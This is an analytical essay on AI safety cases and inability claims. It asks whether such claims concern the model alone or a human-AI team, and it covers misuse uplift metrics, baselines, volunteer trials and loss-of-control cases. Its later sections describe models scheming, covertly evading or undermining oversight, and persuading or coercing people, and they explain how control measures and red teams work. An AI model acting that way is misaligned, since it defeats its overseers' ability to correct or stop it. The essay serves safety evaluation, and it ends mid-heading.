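# Misuse, misalignment and the unit of an AI inability claim: the model alone or the human-AI team

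## What is an inability claim, and whose inability does it describe?

An inability claim is a claim that an AI system is too weak to cause a given serious harm, even with its safeguards removed. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rely on such claims when deciding whether to release a model. They test the model on tasks related to harms such as weapons-making or computer intrusion, see it fail, and conclude that it is safe to release in that respect. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this as the argument people make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

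A model that fails at a task by itself may still help a person succeed at it. A developer who writes "the system cannot do this" therefore has to decide what "the system" covers, which is called the unit of the claim. In a model-alone claim, the unit is the model with its tools and scaffold (the surrounding software that gives it memory and tools and lets it work in repeated steps). In a team-level claim, the unit is a person of some stated kind together with the model.

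### Safety cases

An inability claim usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to aviation, rail, healthcare and self-driving cars.

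A safety case, unlike a checklist, concerns outcomes. A developer who has followed every recommended test procedure may still need to explain why the results mean that the risk is low enough. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be a numerical limit. In the paper's example, risk is unacceptable once the yearly probability of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The scope sets out where the argument holds: who can access the model and how, for how long, and which later changes would require the developer to write a new case.

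A common way to lay out the argument is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule that connects the claim to whatever supports it, and evidence is the artefact, such as a test log, that establishes the facts.

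Suppose a security class builds a small test network, disconnected from the internet, with flaws like those in real networks. A developer claims that its AI system cannot find a flaw in this network. Nobody can check that directly for every possible flaw and every way of looking, so the developer breaks the claim down into something testable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a worked template for claims about cyberattacks, mostly does this by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits the claim into separate claims that the system cannot find weak passwords, cannot find out-of-date software and cannot find badly set permissions. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to measure, so "cannot find out-of-date software in the network" becomes "fails a set of practice exercises on out-of-date software".

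Each move depends on a side-claim, a supporting claim that must hold for the move to be valid. The decomposition is valid only if the list of flaws is complete, and the substitution is valid only if the exercises resemble the real network. Goemans and colleagues also have the developer write down the defeaters, the known ways the evidence might fail to support the claim. An obvious defeater here is that the testers may have given the system poor instructions and so seen less than it can do.

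Feakins and colleagues, who write from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, think that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests that end without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety. They object that AI safety cases tend to start at release and to rest on the developer having looked for problems and found none. This objection applies especially to inability claims, because the evidence for them is almost entirely failed attempts. Those attempts are informative only if the right party made them under the right conditions.

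### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the inability argument the form that later writers took up. They introduce it with a robber and a diamond. A robber who is an infant cannot steal the diamond, guarded or not, and that is inability; a control argument rests instead on safeguards (the robber is in jail), and a trustworthiness argument on good conduct (the robber does not steal). Spelled out for an AI system, inability takes six supporting claims:

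1. A red team, people who play the attacker, has worked out strategies by which users, AI systems or both could cause the harm if the system were unrestricted, for instance if anyone could download it.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the harmful ones, such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, here on demonstrations of how to do them.
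4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing during the period of use, as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is competitive enough with real users, and with the AI systems themselves, at thinking up strategies.

Clymer and colleagues single out the red team's competence as hard to justify. No team thinks of everything, and somebody may build a better scaffold after release. They propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the system also fails much easier versions of the task. On the test network, the developer might show that the model cannot recognise a flaw even when someone points it to the right machine. The argument is practical and can be strong for weak systems, but Clymer and colleagues expect it to stop working as systems become more capable. They judge that a system able to automate half of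 all cognitive tasks would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities.

Removing the restrictions means that the developer's safeguards do not count, but it does not settle whether a person helps. The 2024 formulation covers both possibilities with the phrase "users and/or AI systems". Its examples show how easily the unit can shift between the harm and the test. In one, terrorists use an AI system to develop a bioweapon, and the proxy task is for the system to score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development. A person takes part in the harm but not in the test, so the developer still has to show how the model's correct answers relate to what a terrorist could do with them. In another example, no person helps with either the harm or the test. AI systems acquire destructive power autonomously, and the proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk,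 an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

Later wordings differ on who would be attempting the harm. Buhl and colleagues describe a system not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", so the system is the one making the attempt. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes the sample claim that the AI system cannot "uplift cyberattackers", where the attackers are people and the system assists them. (Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available means.) Buhl is an author of both papers, and both call the argument inability. The two claims are compatible, since a system can be unable to attack and also unable to help, but they are distinct, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other.

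### Misuse and misalignment

Developers usually choose between the two claims according to the kind of danger they have in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorts severe risks. The laboratory sorts them by which party, if any, has bad intent, on the grounds that defending against a hostile person differs a good deal from defending against a hostile machine.

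Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause, against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, so the adversary is the AI rather than the user. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the model or its training and which the designers would not endorse, including a learned bias that the model could not put into words. If the system instead causes harm because it lacked some fact about its surroundings, as when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, they call the result a mistake. Active loss of control, in which a model's own actions leave humans unable to direct, correct or shut it down, falls under misalignment.

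These definitions identify who intends harm, but not how the work is divided between the user and the model. A user with bad intent who carries out nine of ten steps and asks the model about the tenth is misusing it, and so is one who types a single sentence and leaves the rest to the model.

### What "the system cannot do X" leaves out

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a statement about a particular object. By that definition, "the system cannot find a flaw in the test network" is incomplete without the object it describes and the conditions under which it holds.

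Human help can turn a model's failure into a success. Suppose the model lists forty oddities in the network, one of which is the flaw, but then pursues a different one and fails when working alone. A student reading the list might recognise the right entry and tell the model to go back to it, so that the pair succeeds.

An inability claim also depends on how well the target is defended. A network is harder to attack when an administrator watches the logs and cuts off intruders. An inability claim excludes the developer's own safeguards by definition, but the target's defences are part of the environment, and the developer has to decide whether to count them. Leaving them out is the cautious choice, but it makes the claim harder to support, because the claim must then hold even when the target is undefended. An infant, for example, could not steal even an unguarded diamond.

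How strongly a failed test suggests inability depends on the tester's tools and budget. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), and a tester who stopped there would probably report inability. Someone who could pay for 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of success.

The last condition is the baseline for comparison. A professional security tester would find a flaw in the class's network without any AI, so "the tester and the model together cannot find a flaw" is false regardless of what the model can do. A claim about a person and a model is about the model only if it has a baseline, usually the same kind of person without the model. Shah and colleagues include a baseline in their capability thresholds, which mark the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance an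 actor's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools".

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Its failures support an inability claim about the model alone on that network, but not about a professional working with it, because AISI designed the test to measure what models can do autonomously.

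OpenAI also takes care to specify the human's role in its highest cyber threshold, "Critical". A model reaches it by developing working attacks on many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or by devising and executing novel attacks when given only a high-level goal. After preliminary evaluations of the then-unreleased Astra, the company said it could not rule out that level, which meant it could no longer make the inability claim.

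With the conditions filled in, the example from the security class becomes two claims. Here is the model-alone version: *with its safeguards removed, ordinary scanning software and 300 attempts, the model cannot find a flaw in the unguarded test network if no person contributes anything after setting the goal.* And here is the team-level version: *with a week, ordinary scanning software and the model, its safeguards removed, a first-year computing student is no likelier to find a flaw in the unguarded test network than a similar student who has a search engine in place of the model.*

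Published work covers both the model alone and the human-AI team. Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is about the model alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises the argument as follows. The model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned objectives, because this would take both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and proxy tasks indicate that the model does not have both. The summary does not mention a human helper. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI agents working towards a common objective, with the human as an integral part of what the evaluator measures. The paper is about useful collaboration, but its definition does not require the objective to be a good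 one.

An attractive way to choose the unit is to base it on the threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by what route, against what target and with what resources. This assumes that knowing who means harm also tells the developer who will be doing the work, a premise that the definitions of misuse and misalignment do not supply. On this view, a proper description of the threat determines the unit. In misuse, the threat includes a human operator, who instructs the model and acts on its output, so the claim should be about the team; testing the model alone would leave out half of the attacker. In loss of control, nobody is helping the model and people may be working to stop it, so the claim should be about the model alone; a test that supplied a cooperative expert would include help the model would never get.

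## Why does a misuse claim include the human operator?

A person who misuses a model to cause harm has to complete every step, and the model usually helps with only some of them. Someone planning a cyberattack picks the target, obtains accounts and machines, judges which of the model's suggestions are worth trying and deals with whatever goes wrong. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from a body within NIST, the US standards agency, states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". They also depend on the motives, resources and constraints of the people involved, and on the defences they face.

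Every task in the chain has to succeed, so a weakness in the model matters only if the person cannot make up for it. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model completes three of them 90% of the time but always fails at the fourth, so it never succeeds alone. A student completes the step the model fails 90% of the time and the others only 20%, 30% and 20% of the time, so the student alone succeeds in about 1% of attempts (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.011). If each step goes to whichever of them is better at it, the pair succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.656). These numbers are invented, and the calculations hold only if the steps are independent and the student knows when to take over, which a real student may not. But a developer who reported only the model's 0% success rate would leave out the misuse risk, which comes from a person using the model.

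Many real tasks do not split cleanly into a model's part and a person's part. For those tasks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute regards testing the human-AI team as the only way to get a "directly meaningful indicator of performance". The operator also matters when a developer relies on safeguards instead of the model's inability. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that estimates how much effort people need to get round the safeguards, then uses a quantitative "uplift model" to estimate how much that effort would deter them.

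### From the claim to a test score

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows how a developer might make a claim about a person and a model measurable. Its top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They deliberately keep this limit qualitative because they think a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently deliver. They then separate conventional attacks from novel ones, and the inability argument covers only the conventional ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They concede that a new kind of attack might do its damage before the monitoring catches it.

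For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each with a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. In the worked example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert discover and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. A specific misuse claim therefore includes the human operator, who is the threat actor.

Goemans and colleagues rank threat actors in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice, such as a disgruntled worker who cannot code, to a well-resourced nation state that may work for years and spend up to a billion dollars on one operation. The next tier up from the novice is the technical non-expert, who might be a data analyst with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. A cybersecurity apprentice has the same budget and time but one to three years of professional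 experience. In the template, uplift means using the system to perform like an actor in a higher tier. So "cannot uplift" means that a technical non-expert using the system does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The template's definition of uplift is coarse. A non-expert who gets noticeably better but stays below the apprentice tier has received no uplift under this definition, and a well-resourced nation state cannot receive any because it is already in the top tier. The definition works best near the lowest tier, where the worry is that people who could not attack before become able to.

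The developer cannot have testers attack a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks instead. The template uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden string. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. Each suite needs score thresholds that correspond to the tiers. To set them, the developer has to know how each kind of person performs without the system, for example with internet search alone. If unaided non-experts solved 10% of the exercises and unaided apprentices solved 40%, the threshold would be 40%. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure these baselines by experiment but also accept expert estimates.

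That leaves the choice of how to run the test, and the template allows three setups:

- In a fully automated test, the model works through the exercises as an agent with no human help.
- In an automated test with human oversight, a person can add prompts, adjust the scaffold or give hints. The evaluator can vary the amount of help to find the least that the model needs in order to succeed.
- In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the exercises with the system through a chat interface, and the evaluator compares them with people who lack it.

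An argument about people includes automated tests because automation is one way an operator can use the model. An attacker with technical skills could build an agent around the model, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

However, the sample claim at the lowest level of the template is that the AI system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on the discovery suite, while the risk model concerns a non-expert using the system. If the score comes from an uplift experiment, both concern a person using the system. If it comes from an automated run, the developer needs a further side-claim that a non-expert with the system would do no better than the system alone. Goemans and colleagues include side-claims about whether the tasks, thresholds and setups are adequate. This one could fall under any of them, but they do not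 state it explicitly.

### Why the claim has to be marginal

A team-level claim needs a baseline because some people, like the professional security tester, would succeed without the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly notes that some actors pursuing chemical and biological threats already have a high chance of success by certain routes, such as work in a professional laboratory, so access to a model adds less for them. The developer can therefore truthfully deny only that the model seriously increases people's chance of success.

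*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, defines material uplift as the increase in an adversary's capability over what publicly available research and tools already allow. This comparison matters because model-assisted plans sometimes received ratings on a par with expert instruction in domains where the study did not confirm material uplift.

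However, "without the model" can mean several things. The template's definition of a technical non-expert includes access to commercial AI models, but its example of an unaided baseline is a person relying on internet search. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people experienced in running uplift studies, reports that everyday use of AI at work makes it hard to define a control group and to keep AI out of it. Comparing a new model with a search engine measures what AI adds in general, while comparing it with models already on the market measures what the new release adds. The addition from one release will usually be smaller, but five releases that each raise a novice's chances of success by three percentage points raise them by fifteen in total, even though each release stays under a five-point limit.

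Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so the word alone does not show whether a claim includes a human operator. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute uses it for help that bad actors get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for a change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human. A developer who writes "no uplift" in a safety case therefore has to say which meaning is intended.

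### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let H be the rate at which people of a given kind succeed with ordinary tools, and HAI the rate at which they succeed when they also have the model. Uplift is either the difference, HAI − H, or the ratio, U = HAI / H. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure. A value of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a value of 5 means people succeed five times as often with it. They like the ratio partly because it has no units, so evaluators can compare studies that measure different things.

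Difference and ratio can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Take an invented novice and an invented expert who each attempt the same attack:

| Person | Success rate alone | Success rate with the model | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 |
| Expert | 60% | 66% | 6 points | 1.1 |

The model raises the novice's success rate by a far larger ratio than the expert's, but it adds twice as many percentage points to the expert's. Only the increase in percentage points converts directly into extra attacks, with three more successes per hundred attempts by novices and six more per hundred by experts. Which group deserves more concern then depends on how many people are in each. If 1,000 novices and 20 experts each try once, the model adds 30 successful attacks by novices and about one by experts. The added harm from the two groups is equal when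 there are twice as many novices as experts, assuming that a success does the same damage whoever achieves it (an expert's may well do more).

The ratio U also has a ceiling of 1/H, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The expert in the table could therefore never score above 1.67, even if the model made every attack succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making studies large enough to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and they give U ≥ 5 as an example. A group that succeeds more than 20% of the time without the model cannot reach that value, so a developer who applied it to attackers this skilled would clear the model however much it helped them.

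A ratio's advantage of having no units also holds only for measures with a true zero. If a panel scores attack plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If the panel relabels the same scale as 1 to 11, the average rises from 3 to 5 and the ratio is 1.67, although the difference is still two points.

When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the division is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the model has enabled someone to do a harmful thing they could not do before. They think this calls for the highest level of scrutiny. Their view has some merit, because a rise from 0% to 3% is the same size as a rise from 2% to 5%, but only the rise from zero adds people to the pool of possible attackers.

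If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite whether the model raises success to 1% or to 90%. The true unaided rate may also be above zero. If 20 unaided volunteers all fail, their true success rate could still be about 14% (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so one lucky success in the group with the model would produce an infinite ratio on very little evidence. If everybody in both groups fails, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Reporting both rates and the number of participants avoids most of these problems and takes almost no extra work.

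An evaluator who looks only at success per attempt will miss some of the ways a model can add risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists three ways a model can increase cyberattacks, which are automation (more attacks for the same effort), attainment (a better chance of success) and accessibility (more people able to attack). In its example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 0.8 of the time it used to, so the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The added risk is a quarter of the baseline, although no single attack has become more likely to succeed. The institute warns that real effects will rarely be this linear, since the extra targets may be harder, or attacks that take less effort may attract more attackers.

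*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines these effects by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success. In its nine scenarios, no single factor accounts for most of the increase. An inability claim that covers only the probability of success would therefore miss much of the danger. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for an account of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks.

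### Which actors the claim has to cover

A team-level claim applies only to the kind of person it names. Gupta and colleagues set limits on participants' training in advance. For the chemical part of their study, participants must have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and may have started but not finished an undergraduate major in the field. For the nuclear part, there is no minimum, and the maximum is two courses in nuclear science. They chose people with a little training because developers' safety frameworks mostly define their thresholds for non-experts. The choice is reasonable, but it excludes complete beginners from the chemical part and skilled people from both parts, so the study cannot support a claim about a graduate chemist.

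Testing every kind of attacker against every target would take far too long, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that the developer evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities to cause harm. If the system cannot enable even these, they think it unlikely that another area is of high concern.

A model working alone that cannot find a flaw in a toy program will probably not find one in a hardened operating system. This inference is weaker when a person uses the model, because the person who would carry out a harder attack is also better at using it. If one in ten of a model's suggestions is right, a novice who cannot tell which one gains little, but an expert can check all ten in an afternoon and keep the good one. The expert's advantage depends on checking being quick, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model might need high accuracy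 when a human operator has to validate each vulnerability it reports. Where checking is quick, a model could be useful to a practitioner even if it fails to raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

Murray and colleagues studied nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateur hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In their results, AI does not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. This gives no support to the idea that the weakest attacker can represent the others, though the evidence is weak. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a language model simulated the experts for the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The AI systems they took as the state of the art date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

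An evaluator's choice of scenarios can also hide the worst cases. Murray and colleagues removed combinations they judged unrealistic, such as hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure, which hobbyists are generally unable to do. Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, build their worked example on a technical non-expert attacking that kind of target. If a developer removes every combination in which the attacker currently fails, the list loses the cases where H is zero and a capable model could create a new threat. A realism filter should probably be based on motive and access, but not current skill.

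For chemical and biological threats, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests three profiles of attackers outside government: a lone actor or small group with limited expertise, an individual with doctorate-level training, and an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to facilities. It also suggests that evaluators consider how well each attacker can use a model, including whether they could fine-tune it on private data or steal its weights (its numerical parameters). A developer who followed this advice would need to support three inability claims, each with its own baseline, and might well succeed with one and fail with another.

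### Volunteers in place of attackers

Participants in uplift trials are not attackers, so it is fair to question how well their results apply to attackers. Most of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls drawing participants from a truly representative population "probably impossible" and predicts that most such studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and already know something about AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many real threat actors, and that people with security clearance may have expertise those actors lack.

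It is hard to say in general which way this biases the result. Suppose that a model would raise the success rate of real non-experts from 2% to 5%, and that it raises the rate of the company engineers who stand in for them from 15% to 20%. The trial then overstates the difference (five percentage points instead of three) and understates the ratio (1.3 instead of 2.5). Motivation also matters, because a volunteer who gives up after an afternoon is a poor guide to what someone with a grievance would do over several weeks.

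Goemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that volunteers' motives and practical constraints may differ from those of real attackers. They suggest supplementing experiments with expert judgement about how a given threat actor would perform, and with prediction evaluations, which test how well someone can forecast the results of a model evaluation under untried conditions. They also recommend conservative thresholds in case attackers get more out of a model than the testers did, and such thresholds would help here too. If apprentices score 40%, the developer could set the limit at 25%, so that a modest error about the volunteers would not overturn the conclusion.

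Expert judgement, forecasts and conservative thresholds each help somewhat. However, the nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted differed widely on quantities such as the number of attackers, and one estimated AI-assisted attacks at a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Forecasts are hard to score when nobody can put real attackers through the trial. Conservative thresholds are the most dependable of the three, but a steadily improving model will cross a lower threshold sooner, so the developer will lose the inability claim earlier.

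The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests giving teams that test safeguards extra resources or an easier task to compensate for their disadvantages. This needs care in an uplift trial, because an easier task also raises the scores of the people without the model and can shrink the gap that the trial is meant to measure.

Goemans and colleagues concede that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability safety case less credible. They are right, but the claim should still include the person. A developer who tests only the model still has to infer from its score what a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare could do with it, and has no data from volunteers to support that inference.

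## What does a loss-of-control claim assume about humans?

In a loss-of-control threat, unlike in misuse, the operator is among those who lose control of the model. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the danger as misaligned models interfering with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Nobody in this scenario wants the model to succeed, so it has to do the harmful work itself. The default unit of the claim is therefore the model with its tools and scaffold.

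In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They explicitly consider only scenarios in which AI systems are "the primary actors", but grant that many of the same scenarios could also arise from misuse, from insiders or from people and AI systems working together.

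The tools belong in the unit because the model would have them when it acted. A company that uses a model as a programmer gives it a terminal, a code repository and perhaps some memory of earlier work, so a test without these would understate what the model can do. It is also risky to leave out tools just because the company does not plan to provide them. Balesni and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous system could acquire them without anyone deciding to grant them.

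### Why there is no baseline

A loss-of-control claim, unlike a team-level one, has no baseline, because there is no attempt without the model. The unaided success rate, H, is zero by definition, so subtracting it leaves the model's own success rate, and dividing by it is undefined. The claim is therefore absolute. In Shah and colleagues' wording, the system is unable to cause severe harm "even if it was trying to do so".

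This affects which results count against the claim. A model that finds the flaw in the class's test network may add little to what a professional security tester can do. But finding the flaw still counts fully against a loss-of-control claim, because the model would be an additional attacker even if its skills were ordinary.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an absolute limit with RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants an AI agent to write its code. RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, and it allots a quarter of that, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Neither limit refers to the harm that RobotCorp's human programmers might do.

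A marginal version of the claim is conceivable. A company that replaces a programmer with an AI agent also removes the risk that the programmer would sabotage its code, so it could reasonably ask whether the total risk goes up or down. But copies of a model share the same weights, so they may share the same fault. If each of 1,000 programmers independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a saboteur, the company should expect about one saboteur. If it instead used 1,000 copies of a model that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, probably none would be misaligned, but all 1,000 might be. The average is the same, but a human workforce is a poor baseline for copies that could all fail together.

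### No helper, and an active opponent

Loss-of-control claims usually assume that no human helps the model, and many also assume that humans are trying to stop it. These are separate assumptions, since an engineer who is asleep at home neither helps the model nor opposes it. They are easy to confuse because both come from the image of a lone model facing its overseers.

Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps and the model completes each one 90% of the time. A cooperative expert would raise that to 98%, and overseers who were watching would block each step 20% of the time. If all these invented chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds at the following rates:

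| | No human helps | An expert helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the model | 35% | 82% |
| Overseers oppose the model | 4% | 9% |

Leaving out the expert lowers the success rate from 82% to 35%, and adding overseers lowers it to 4%. A developer can count the reduction from leaving out the expert if the threat includes no helper. If the overseers stop watching, the rate returns to 35% without any change in the model.

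Balesni and colleagues define an inability argument as one that holds "even without human attempts to prevent" the act, so the relevant figure is 35%. A developer who relies on the 4% figure is making what they call a harm control argument, in which protective measures stop a system that could otherwise cause the harm. They also describe control as a form of inability argument that takes those measures into account, so the terms overlap somewhat.

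To make a control argument, the developer also has to show that the red team has a real incentive to find flaws and is better than the AI system at defeating the control measures. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the red team is better at this. The measures must stay effective even as human reviewers grow less vigilant, and it must be impossible for anyone to steal the model and run it without them.

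Developers do not always make clear whether their loss-of-control claims account for human opposition. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes an exploratory misalignment threshold at which a model could potentially undermine human control, "assuming no additional mitigations were applied". This excludes special safeguards, but the word "additional" leaves it unclear whether the threshold assumes the company's ordinary code review and security remain in place.

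The no-helper assumption also needs care, because people routinely help a deployed model by setting its tasks, giving it documents and granting it permissions, without meaning any harm. A model might also persuade someone to help. Balesni and colleagues list the ability to persuade or coerce people in powerful positions among the capabilities through which a scheming system could cause harm. "No human helps" is therefore best read as meaning that nobody sets out to further the harmful goal. Ordinary inputs are part of the model's environment, and any help it gets by persuasion counts as its own ability.

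### Inability to scheme and inability to cause the harm

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If the factors were 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%. They offer this to organise the reasoning and warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated. An argument that the system cannot scheme lowers the first factor, and an argument that it cannot cause the harm lowers the last. Control measures also lower the last factor, which may be one reason people confuse control with inability.

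To scheme, a system must recognise that a party with opposing goals can affect its success through oversight. It must then respond strategically by playing along for a while, evading or weakening the oversight, or trying to change that party's goals. Balesni and colleagues call the inability to reason this way "scheming inability".

Balesni and colleagues' definition of scheming assumes a human opponent, because a system needs to hide only if somebody is looking. A system that cannot scheme may still do great damage openly. They say that the lack of scheming makes harmful behaviour "easy to catch", which helps only if someone is there to catch it and can act in time. They list as a separate assumption that a system without scheming reasoning will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Inability to scheme is a claim about the model alone, but concluding from it that the model is safe usually relies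 on humans who oppose the model.

Harm inability means that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody applied any control measures, so the claim does not depend on those humans. It may cover every setting or only a given one. In one of their examples, a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if its only job was to classify inputs, without a scratchpad for intermediate reasoning. Developers also use some of the relevant tests, such as those for cyberattacks and weapons development, to assess misuse. Others, such as tests for sabotage of AI research, are not typically part of a misuse assessment, so a model that looks safe on the misuse tests may still need further tests for harm inability.

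Each form has a practical drawback. A developer who argues that a model is unable to cause harm has to test every important route to harm. Shah and colleagues note that testing for scheming-related abilities avoids this, since one argument can cover many kinds of harm. But they expect models to acquire those abilities before the ability to carry out specific harms, in which case the argument from scheming inability would stop holding first. In April 2025 they already thought that inability cases for misalignment might soon stop applying.

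*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, contains both kinds of reasoning. External testers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same scheming capability as other models they had evaluated. They also judged that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed, which is a claim of harm inability. Google DeepMind's own evaluations supported a low risk of severe harm because the models had limited situational awareness. This reasoning is closer to a claim of scheming inability.

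### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* divides the argument into two branches. The first is that a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

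The requirement for stealth assumes that humans under ordinary workplace oversight, except perhaps the most skilled, cannot cause severe harm. It also assumes that AI systems inside the company will face oversight that is at least as strong and effective. DeepMind uses the comparison with the best humans to measure how hard it is to get past the company's oversight, and does not subtract a human baseline from the model's risk.

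Six reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. Two of them then took one branch each, looked for flaws in every step and criticised each other's work. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety cases.

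The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and structuring it clearly. They could not tell whether it had supported a deployment decision or was a research exercise, so the standard they took from safety-critical industries may have been stricter than DeepMind intended. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

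### What counted as the AI model

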